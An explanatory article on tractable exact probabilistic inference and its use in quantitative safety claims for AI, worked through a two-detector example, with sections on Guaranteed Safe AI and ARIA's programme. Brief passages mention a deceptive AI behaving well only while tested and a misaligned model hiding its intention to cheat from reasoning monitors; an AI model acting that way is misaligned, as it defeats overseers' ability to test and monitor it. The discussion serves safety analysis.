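# Tractable exact probabilistic inference and its role in trustworthy AI

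## Probability models, queries and exact answers

A probability model describes an uncertain situation by listing its variables and assigning a probability to every combination of values they can take. A query is a question put to the model, such as how likely an event is given some observations. Exact inference computes the answer implied by the model, without sampling or any other approximation except computer rounding. *Probabilistic Circuits*, by Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, recounts that the classical models of the 1960s, such as the hidden Markov model and the Kalman filter, came with fast exact algorithms. The far more expressive neural models of recent years mostly lack such algorithms. Researchers in tractable inference look for models that are expressive enough to be useful and simple enough to query exactly.

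### The two-detector example

A safety system has two detectors. A hazard occurs with probability 0.01. The power fails with probability 0.001, independently of the hazard. Each detector catches a hazard with probability 0.95, independently of the other, unless the power fails, which disables both. How likely is a missed hazard?

Four yes-or-no variables describe the situation: $H$ (there is a hazard), $F$ (the power has failed), and $D_1$ and $D_2$ (detector 1 or 2 catches a hazard). With no hazard there is nothing to catch, so $D_1$ and $D_2$ are then both 0. Four binary variables have 16 combinations of values, or "worlds". Nine of them are impossible here, and these are the other seven:

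| $H$ | $F$ | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.009015975 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.000474525 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.000474525 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000024975 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 |

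The last two rows are the missed hazards. Their sum is

$$0.01 \times (0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.05 \times 0.05) = 3.4975 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about one occasion in 28,600.

### What one can ask

The table is a joint distribution, a function $p(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ that gives the probability of the variables taking the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together. The simplest query is to look up a single row. Other queries require further computation on the table.

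A marginal probability concerns only some of the variables, $y$, and comes from adding up over all values of the rest, $z$:

$$p(y) = \sum_z p(y, z).$$

A conditional probability is the probability of $y$ once $z$ is known, and is a ratio of two such quantities:

$$p(y \mid z) = \frac{p(y, z)}{p(z)}.$$

An expectation is the average of some quantity $g$, weighted by probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(X)] = \sum_x p(x)\, g(x).$$

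The most probable explanation is the likeliest assignment to all the unobserved variables $y$ given the evidence $e$:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \, p(y \mid e).$$

Continuous variables have densities in place of probabilities, and integrals replace the sums.

In the example, the probability that the power had failed, given a missed hazard, is $10^{-5} / (3.4975 \times 10^{-5})$, or about 0.286. The power fails only once in a thousand occasions, but these failures account for more than a quarter of the misses. The most probable explanation of a miss is still that the power was on and both detectors failed separately, with probability 0.714. Given a hazard, the expected number of detectors that catch it is 2 × 0.999 × 0.95 = 1.8981.

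Marginals matter most because conditioning also requires them. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, gives a medical example in which a model relates a patient's cerebral blood flow to 20 measurements from EEG electrodes, and two of the electrodes fail. The right prediction conditions on the 18 remaining readings and integrates over the two missing ones. The joint distribution determines this prediction, but a neural network trained only to predict blood flow from all 20 readings offers no principled way to make it.

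For continuous variables, the most probable explanation is the point where the density is highest, and that point can lie in a region with very little probability. Peharz constructs a distribution with 99.9% of its mass in a broad hump around −10 and 0.1% in a very narrow spike at 9. The spike is higher, so the "most probable" value is 9. The mean, which minimises the expected squared error, is −9.981. Many authors call the most probable explanation query MAP, for maximum a posteriori, while others, such as Dechter (2013) in *Bucket elimination*, keep that name for a harder query that maximises over some variables after summing out the rest.

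### Why the sums are expensive, and how to shrink them

Every formula above except the table lookup runs over combinations of values. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with three binary variables. Fixing the first at 0 leaves four combinations of the other two, and the marginal is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.25. Summing over $n$ binary variables this way takes $2^n$ terms, which is about a billion for $n = 30$ and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for $n = 300$.

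Storing the table is just as hopeless, so practical models keep the joint distribution in pieces. A Bayesian network does this with a directed graph that has no cycles. Each variable is a node, and arrows run into it from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends. Each node carries a small table: the probabilities of its own values for every combination of its parents' values. The joint distribution is the product of these tables:

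$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

For ten binary variables with at most three parents each, 80 numbers are enough, where the full table needs 1,023. The two detectors have the network

$$p(h, f, d_1, d_2) = p(h)\, p(f)\, p(d_1 \mid h, f)\, p(d_2 \mid h, f).$$

The product form also saves time. Since $ab + ac = a(b + c)$, any factor that does not mention the variable being summed can move outside the sum. The calculation of the missed hazard already used this trick: the 0.01 stands in front of the bracket because $p(h)$ does not depend on whether the power failed. Or take the probability that detector 1 misses a hazard, whatever detector 2 does:

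$$p(h{=}1) \sum_f p(f)\, p(d_1{=}0 \mid h{=}1, f) \sum_{d_2} p(d_2 \mid h{=}1, f).$$

The innermost sum adds the probabilities of all of detector 2's possible outcomes, so it equals 1 and drops out. This leaves 0.01 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 5.095 × 10⁻⁴.

Variable elimination applies this systematically. The algorithm picks a variable, multiplies together only the tables that mention it, sums it out, and puts the resulting smaller table back among the others. It then repeats this with the next variable. In a chain of 100 binary variables, each depending only on the one before, the naive sum for the last variable has $2^{99}$ terms, about 6 × 10²⁹. Eliminating variables from the front of the chain takes 99 steps of four multiplications each.

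The graph is not always so kind. Dechter's example has six variables, in which $b$ and $c$ depend on $a$, $d$ depends on $a$ and $b$, $e$ depends on $b$ and $c$, and $g$ depends on $e$. Suppose $g$ has been observed and the question concerns $a$. Pushing the sums inward gives

$$p(a, g) = p(a) \sum_c p(c \mid a) \sum_b p(b \mid a) \Big[\sum_d p(d \mid a, b)\Big] \sum_e p(e \mid b, c)\, p(g \mid e).$$

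We evaluate the sums from right to left. Summing over $e$ leaves a table in $b$ and $c$, and summing over $d$ gives 1. Summing over $b$ then leaves a table in $a$ and $c$, and summing over $c$ leaves a table in $a$ alone. No step involves more than three variables.

The time and memory required, however, depend on the order in which variables are eliminated. For a query that does not concern $a$, one could eliminate $a$ first, but this would combine the four tables that contain it into a new table over $b$, $c$ and $d$. Dechter proves that time and memory grow exponentially with the number of variables in the largest table that the chosen order creates, but only linearly with the number of variables in the network. The smallest value that any order can achieve for the size of this largest table is the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. Observations help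 because a variable with a known value no longer links its neighbours. In the same network, fixing $b$ and processing it first leaves only tables in one variable. Replacing each sum with a maximum turns the procedure into an algorithm for finding the most probable explanation.

### Tractable for which questions?

Whether a model is tractable depends on the query. Choi and colleagues call a class of queries $Q$ tractable on a family of models $M$ if, for every query in $Q$ and every model $m$ in $M$, one can compute the exact answer in time polynomial in the size of $m$. In a Bayesian network with $n$ variables, for example, the probability of a complete assignment is a product of $n$ table entries, but computing marginals is intractable in the worst case, when the treewidth is large. Broadrick and colleagues point out that, in general, being able to evaluate a function quickly is a much weaker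 property than being able to sum it quickly.

*Probabilistic Circuits*, a 2020 conference tutorial by Vergari, Choi and colleagues, compares the common model families on this basis. The table below follows their comparison and adds diffusion models, which Peharz covers. "No" means no exact polynomial-time method is known for the family in general.

| Model family | Probability or density of a complete assignment | Marginals and conditionals | Most probable assignment |
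|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent variables | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree-shaped Bayesian networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixtures of simple models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bayesian networks in general | Yes | No | No |
| Autoregressive networks | Yes | Only along the fixed order | No |
| Normalizing flows | Yes | No | No |
| Variational autoencoders | No, a lower bound | No | No |
| Diffusion models | Usually an estimate | No | No |
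| Generative adversarial networks | No | No | No |

Autoregressive networks, which include most large language models, factor the probability of a sequence into next-symbol probabilities, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. The probability of a given text is therefore a product of these terms, and a model can condition on an opening by continuing from it. Queries about later symbols can be harder. To find the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love", for example, one must add up the probabilities of all the texts that could precede it, and their number grows exponentially with the length (*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, 2025). In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that finding the most probable sequence is NP-hard, and that computing the total probability of stopping at exactly a given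 length is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

The difficulty comes from how much of the past the model depends on. In a finite-state Markov model, a bounded state summarises the relevant past, so an algorithm can work through the sequence state by state, as in the chain above. A general autoregressive model may depend on the entire text so far, so no such summary is available. If a user asks a language model for a line of exactly twelve syllables, ordinary decoding methods may well produce one, but their outputs do not in general follow the model's conditional distribution over twelve-syllable lines.

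Normalizing flows start from simple random noise $z$ and pass it through an invertible function $f$ to produce data $x = f(z)$. Because $f$ is invertible, each $x$ comes from exactly one $z$, and its density is the density of that $z$ divided by the factor by which $f$ stretches volume there:

$$p_X(x) = \frac{p_Z(z)}{|\det J_f(z)|}, \qquad z = f^{-1}(x),$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$.

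In *Composing Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems*, Whang, Lindgren and Dimakis (2020) show that for a widely used type of flow, sampling some of the inputs conditional on exact values for the others is computationally hard, even if the samples need only be approximately right. Their own method instead lets the observed values deviate a little.

Variational autoencoders also start from noise, but many values of $z$ can produce the same $x$, so $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$. This integral usually has no exact solution because it contains a neural network, so training maximises a lower bound on $\log p(x)$ instead. Generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce samples that a second network misclassifies as real data, generally provide no density.

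Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, are the least clear-cut case. Their learned denoiser defines a deterministic flow with velocity $v_t$, and the log-density changes along its path at the rate $-\nabla \cdot v_t$. Integrating that rate would give the model's density exactly, but in practice a numerical solver takes finite steps. The divergence also takes so much computation in high dimensions that scalable implementations estimate it from random samples, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains. For text diffusion models, *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports a variational bound as its main measure and checks it against a sampling estimator whose bias shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

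### Inference error, model error and calibration

Inference error is the gap between the answer an algorithm returns and the answer the model implies, while model error is the gap between that implied answer and the truth. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events given a probability of 10% should happen.

The detector example shows that model error and inference error can occur separately. Suppose the description above is accurate, and an engineer builds a model that leaves out the power failure. Exact inference on that model returns 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. This is too low by almost 10⁻⁵, all of it model error because the inference is exact. A colleague who simulates the full model and gets 5 × 10⁻⁵ has no model error but an inference error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Exact methods remove only inference error.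 Peharz, an advocate of these methods, warns that if a model differs too much from reality, every inference drawn from it is worthless.

This distinction is easy to miss with learned models, because a computed likelihood looks like a fact about the data. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026), which uses diffusion models to estimate the probabilities of extreme weather, notes that the computed density belongs to the distribution the model has learned, not the true one. A model that fits well on average may still give an inaccurate density for a single event. Calibration is hardest to check for rare events. The two-detector system should miss a hazard about once in 28,600 occasions, so a record of 10,000 occasions would most likely contain no miss, whether the true probability of a miss was 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

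## What exact inference adds to a safety claim

A claim that a system is safe often rests on one number, such as the probability of a missed hazard. Let $\hat p$ be the probability someone states, $p_M$ the probability their model implies, and $p^*$ the true one. The total error is then

$$\hat p - p^* = \underbrace{(\hat p - p_M)}_{\text{inference error}} + \underbrace{(p_M - p^*)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

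Exact inference removes only the first term, and this doesn't always reduce the total error, because the two terms can have opposite signs. The engineer who left out the power failure has a model error of about −10⁻⁵. If a careless simulation of the faulty model had given a result 10⁻⁵ above the model's exact answer, the two errors would have happened to cancel, and the stated probability would have been about right.

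Exact inference makes errors easier to diagnose. If an exact answer disagrees with a long enough record of real events, the model is wrong, because the algorithm cannot have stopped too early. Peharz points out that a decision minimises expected loss if it is based on the true joint distribution and rigorous inference from it, and that optimal decisions need both. Choi and colleagues go further and argue that fields such as health care require exact answers, since approximations without guarantees make decisions brittle. This objection does not apply to every approximate method, because some have a proven error bound.

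### Approximations without a certificate

Variational inference turns a hard sum into an optimisation problem. For observations $e$ and hidden variables $z$, every distribution $q(z)$ gives a lower bound

$$\log p(e) \ge \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{p(e, z)}{q(z)},$$

with equality when $q(z) = p(z \mid e)$. The algorithm searches a convenient family of distributions for the $q$ that makes the bound as high as possible. Take the missed hazard as $e$ and the power failure $F$ as the hidden variable. If $q$ puts all its weight on the power being on, the bound on $p(e)$ is 2.4975 × 10⁻⁵. Splitting the weight evenly raises it to 3.16 × 10⁻⁵, and the best $q$ recovers the exact 3.4975 × 10⁻⁵.

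These are true bounds, but they point the wrong way for a safety claim, which has to show that a failure is *at most* so likely. They also do not carry over to conditional probabilities. Suppose there is a hazard and detector 1 has missed it. How likely is detector 2 to miss it as well? The exact answer is

$$\frac{3.4975 \times 10^{-5}}{5.095 \times 10^{-4}} \approx 0.0686.$$

When $q$ puts all its weight on the power being on, the lower bounds for the numerator and denominator are 2.4975 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.995 × 10⁻⁴, and their ratio is 0.05, which is too low. If the optimiser instead finds the numerator's exact value, the ratio becomes 0.0700, which is too high. An upper bound on the ratio requires an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator, but standard variational training supplies only lower bounds.

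A different weakness of Markov chain Monte Carlo is that it can take extremely long to reach some assignments. It moves from one assignment to another by random steps, designed so that in the long run it visits each assignment in proportion to its probability. In Gibbs sampling, a common version, each step redraws one variable given the current values of all the others. If ten detectors share a power supply, and the chain starts with a hazard present and the power on, it cannot switch the power off while any detector is registering the hazard, because a detector needs power to do so. All ten detectors must first miss at once, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, in each pass through the variables. The chain would therefore need about ten trillion passes, on average, to reach a power failure. Until then, it would estimate the probability of a complete miss as zero, when the true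 value given a hazard is about 0.001.

Practitioners usually check for convergence by running several chains and comparing them, but here all the chains that started with the power on would agree. Mathematicians have proved how many steps are enough for some chains, but not for most models used in practice, so for those models there is no proof that the sampler's output is accurate.

### How many runs a rare event takes

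Simple random sampling does come with a certificate, but rare events make it expensive. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent run. It gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

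Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and even a system that meets this limit could fail the test. The two detectors together miss a hazard about 3.5 times in 100,000 occasions, roughly a third of the limit, but they would have only a 35% chance of getting through 30,000 occasions without a miss.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles with no intervention by its test driver, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for this is not very strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still produce that record 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the record only supports a rate below about three failures per million miles. The paper also notes that the conclusion could stop holding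 if human drivers later became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

An engineer with a model can simulate it instead of running the system. To estimate a probability $p$ with relative standard error $\varepsilon$, the simulation needs

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For $p$ = 3.4975 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard error of 10%, that is about 2.9 million samples, of which only about 100 will be misses. A standard error of 1% takes a hundred times as many. Exact inference gets the answer from one line of arithmetic.

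### Where sampling does better

The formula for $n$ includes the event's probability but not the number of variables. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value, 18,500 samples are enough to estimate any event's probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many variables the model has. Exact inference, by contrast, may be infeasible on a large, densely connected model.

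Raising the confidence level also takes relatively little extra sampling. Fewer than six times as many samples reduce the chance of a larger error from one in twenty to one in a billion. For most purposes, that guarantee is as good as an exact computation, at least when events are common and independent samples are easy to draw. Conditional questions can require many more samples. For example, estimating how often the power had failed when the detectors missed a hazard means discarding all but one in 28,600 simulated samples.

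Importance sampling makes rare events common in the simulation, then weights each sample by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated probability. Forcing a hazard in every run reduces the number of samples needed from 2.9 million to about 28,500. If the simulation also gives the power a 50% chance of failing and each powered detector a 50% chance of missing the hazard, about 325 samples are enough.

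But the designer of such a simulation has to know how failures happen. Suppose the designer makes the detectors miss half the time but leaves the power failure at its true probability of 0.001. With 325 samples, there is a 72% chance that none contains a power failure. In that case the estimate is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, almost 30% too low, but its apparent standard error is only about 10%, so it looks as trustworthy as the good estimate.

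Tests on the real system, unlike calculations on a model, do not depend on the model being right. A power failure during a test will silence the detectors even if the designers forgot to model it. But tests have to resemble the conditions of use, and Dalrymple and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they will for advanced AI. Adversaries look for inputs that the testers missed. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

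### The independence assumption

Models can go wrong through assumptions that look harmless and make the arithmetic easier. Given a hazard, each detector misses it with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.05095. An analyst who measures this rate for each detector, and treats the two as independent, gets

$$0.01 \times 0.05095^2 \approx 2.60 \times 10^{-5},$$

which is about 26% too low. The individual rates are correct, but the power supply links the detectors. Adding more detectors makes the mistake much worse. With four, the independent calculation gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁸, while the true probability is 1.006 × 10⁻⁵, about 150 times as high. No number of extra detectors can bring it below 10⁻⁵, the probability that a hazard coincides with a power failure.

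Treating the detectors as independent is a model error if the analyst's model assumes it, and exact inference will reproduce that error. If the model includes the power failure but a variational method approximates the detectors as independent, the error comes from the inference method, and exact inference will remove it.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic for redundant components. They state that if two components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$ and the failures are independent, both fail at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. They suggest this could apply to several sensors in a car or to several models that screen for malicious inputs. Without independence, the individual rates guarantee only that the two detectors together miss no more often than either one alone, so the probability of a missed hazard is at most 5.095 × 10⁻⁴. That bound holds for any dependence between the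 detectors' misses, but it is almost 15 times the true value.

A correct model of the dependence is therefore worth a lot, and it can also save testing. With the hazard rate and detector accuracy fixed, the probability of a miss depends on the power failure rate $f$ as

$$0.01 \times \big(f + (1-f) \times 0.0025\big),$$

and stays below 10⁻⁴ as long as $f$ is below about 0.0075. About 400 clean checks of the power supply can establish that with 95% confidence, where a test of the whole system needed 30,000 clean runs. The other numbers in the formula need evidence of their own, and so does the claim that nothing else links the detectors. But exact inference has turned a question about a very rare event into questions about more common ones.

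### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes this style of argument for AI in general. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to bear the burden of giving quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their scheme has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
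- a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In the detector example, the Bayesian network is the world model, "the probability of a missed hazard is below 10⁻⁴" is the specification, and the exact calculation is the verifier.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit of infinite computation is at level 6, and most uses of Markov chain Monte Carlo would fall there. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, and level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Exact inference would meet the level 9 standard, since an exact value is also an upper bound.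 World models are ranked on a separate scale, so a better verifier does not raise a world model's level. That scale runs from no world model at all, through black-box simulators and causal models audited by experts, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

World models also have to handle Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a probability. Suppose the engineers know only that the power fails on between 0.01% and 1% of occasions. Exact inference puts the probability of a missed hazard at 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ at the low end of this range and 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ at the high end. The higher figure is above 10⁻⁴, so the verifier should reject the claim, even though a typical failure rate in the range would satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar approach to human behaviour, in which the world model would define a set of possible behaviours and the verifier would have to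 check the specification against each one.

### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately. One is that the guarantee can include the model's own unreliability. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The formula is sound, but it needs a value for $\varepsilon$. Keeping the total risk from model error below 10⁻⁴ over 10,000 steps requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 10⁻⁸, and by the rule above, establishing that by testing alone would take about 300 million steps without a model error.

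They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This seems less convincing, because a planner needs a model that is accurate only along the path it chooses, and it can change course when something unexpected happens. A guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. The people relying on it also have to be able to inspect the model, which may not be possible if the model exists only in the weights of a neural network.

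Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is right, and probably the best argument for the approach. A regulator can ask about a power failure rate written down in a model, but can easily overlook an assumption implicit in a test set. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong while the system runs, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

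Specifications are also a problem because "harm" is vague, and a measurable stand-in for it may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that most approaches to AI safety need to formalise their goals somehow. They also point to narrower tasks with simpler specifications, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

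Verification has traditionally taken a great deal of specialist labour, even for simple software. In 2024, some researchers hoped that AI could take over much of this work, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since built its plans around that possibility.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

Dalrymple launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million in funding and began in mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that can verify its safety.

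In November 2025 ARIA dropped an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page reports that it also cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA now accepts proposals on a rolling basis for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack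 each verified system to test it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The plan still includes probability. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. But the nearest applications are now proofs about software, which is already a formal object, so model error is easier to control. Such proofs can be very useful in practice. Ammann cites a project by the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks, including on a manned helicopter. But proofs can also fail when the model is incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as verification scales up, and wants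 people to audit those most carefully.

### Do developers state probabilities?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

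OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company combines model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes these as four layers of defence, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The summary gives no probability of failure for any layer.

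Assigning a probability to each layer and multiplying them would risk repeating the mistake made with the detectors. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. A misaligned model that kept such intentions out of its reasoning could therefore weaken two layers at once. Any estimate for the whole system would need a probability for shared causes like this one, which separate tests of each layer cannot provide.

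## Weighted model counting

The calculation of the missed hazard fitted on one line because the system has only four variables. For a power grid or a large program, the calculation is too long to write by hand, so weighted model counting uses a general-purpose solver. An engineer describes the event as a logical formula and attaches weights to its variables, and the solver adds up the weights of all the ways to make the formula true. *Model Counting* (Fichte, 2026) lists uses that include analyzing quantum circuits and the reliability of software and power grids.

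### A formula for the missed hazard

A literal is a yes-or-no variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and". Logicians call an assignment that makes a formula true a "model" of it, which gives the method its name but has nothing to do with probability models. Each literal $\ell$ has a weight $w(\ell)$. The weight of an assignment is the product of its literals' weights, and the weighted model count of a formula $\varphi$ is the total weight of its satisfying assignments:

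$$\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi, w) = \sum_{\alpha \text{ satisfies } \varphi} \ \prod_{\ell \in \alpha} w(\ell).$$

If every weight is 1, this is simply the number of satisfying assignments.

Because weights belong to single literals, they can only describe independent variables, and the formula has to express any dependence. The variables $D_1$ and $D_2$ from the earlier table won't do as they stand, since whether a detector catches a hazard depends on the hazard and the power. We can replace them with $W_1$ and $W_2$, where $W_i$ means that detector $i$ would catch a hazard if it had power. A hazard goes unnoticed if the power has failed or if neither detector would catch it:

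$$\varphi = H \wedge (F \vee \neg W_1) \wedge (F \vee \neg W_2).$$

The weights are 0.01 for $H$, 0.001 for $F$ and 0.95 for each $W_i$, and each negation has the remaining probability. Of the 16 assignments, five satisfy the formula:

| $H$ | $F$ | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.025 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 × 10⁻⁷ |
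| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.4975 × 10⁻⁵ |

The weights add up to 3.4975 × 10⁻⁵, as before.

A conditional probability is the ratio of two weighted counts. To find the probability that the power had failed, given a miss, we add $F$ to the formula as another clause. Only the first four rows remain, with a total weight of 10⁻⁵, and dividing this weight by the original count gives 0.286.

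### Encoding any Bayesian network

The formula above took some thought, but there is also a mechanical recipe. Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, credit Chavira and Darwiche (2008) with showing how to turn a Bayesian network into an arithmetic circuit for exact inference, a construction they explain through weighted model counting. The standard encoding has an indicator variable $\lambda_x$ for every value $x$ that a network variable can take, and a parameter variable $\theta_{x \mid u}$ for every entry in the network's tables, where $u = (u_1, \dots, u_k)$ are the values of the parents. Some clauses ensure that exactly one indicator per network variable is true. The others switch on each parameter exactly when its row of the table applies:

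$$\theta_{x \mid u} \Leftrightarrow \lambda_x \wedge \lambda_{u_1} \wedge \dots \wedge \lambda_{u_k}.$$

The literal $\theta_{x \mid u}$ has weight $p(x \mid u)$, and every other literal has weight 1. Each satisfying assignment then describes one world, and its weight is the product of the table entries for that world, which is the world's probability. For evidence $e$ and a query $q$, with $\Delta$ as the encoded network,

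$$p(q \mid e) = \frac{\mathrm{WMC}(\Delta \wedge q \wedge e)}{\mathrm{WMC}(\Delta \wedge e)}.$$

The recipe produces 28 variables and 80 clauses for the two-detector network. But many table entries are 0 or 1. An entry of 1 needs no parameter, and an entry of 0 becomes a single clause that forbids that combination of values. These simplifications leave 16 variables, 38 clauses and seven satisfying assignments, one for each possible world. Fixing the indicators for a hazard that neither detector catches leaves two of these assignments, with weights 2.4975 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵.

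That is still much larger than the handmade formula, which has four variables and three clauses. But a solver that works on clauses can exploit regularities inside the tables, such as the fact that the condition of the detectors no longer matters once the power has failed. Variable elimination as described earlier multiplies whole tables together, whatever numbers they contain.

### How an exact counter works

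Most exact counters are modified SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a single satisfying assignment. A counter has to cover all of them, and *gDMC* (2026) describes the techniques that make this feasible. On the formula for the missed hazard, a counter would go through these steps:

1. **Propagate forced values.** The clause $H$ contains only one literal, so $H$ must be true. The counter records its weight, 0.01, and is left with $(F \vee \neg W_1) \wedge (F \vee \neg W_2)$.
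2. **Branch on a variable.** The counter picks $F$ and adds the counts for its two values. If $F$ is true, both clauses hold and $W_1$ and $W_2$ can take any value, so each contributes 0.95 + 0.05 = 1. This branch is worth 0.001.
3. **Split into components.** If $F$ is false, the clauses $\neg W_1$ and $\neg W_2$ remain. They share no variables, so the counter can count them separately and multiply the results. This branch is worth 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.05. (In practice propagation would already finish the job here, since each clause has only one literal left.)
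4. **Cache the results.** The counter stores the count of each component and looks it up if the same component appears again in another branch.

The outcome is 0.01 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.05), the same expression as in the first calculation.

This formula is too small for the cache to matter. Suppose instead that a tunnel has 100 detectors in a row, each in working order with probability 0.95, and that a hazard can slip through wherever two neighbours are both faulty. The tunnel is fully covered if

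$$(W_1 \vee W_2) \wedge (W_2 \vee W_3) \wedge \dots \wedge (W_{99} \vee W_{100}).$$

If $W_1$ is true, the same problem remains for 99 detectors. If it is false, $W_2$ must be true, and the problem remains for 98. The probability $P_n$ that a row of $n$ detectors has no gap is therefore

$$P_n = 0.95\, P_{n-1} + 0.05 \times 0.95\, P_{n-2}, \qquad P_0 = P_1 = 1.$$

A counter with a cache solves each row length once, in about a hundred steps, and computes a probability of 0.789 that the tunnel is fully covered. Without the cache, it would solve the shorter rows repeatedly, in more than 10²⁰ branches.

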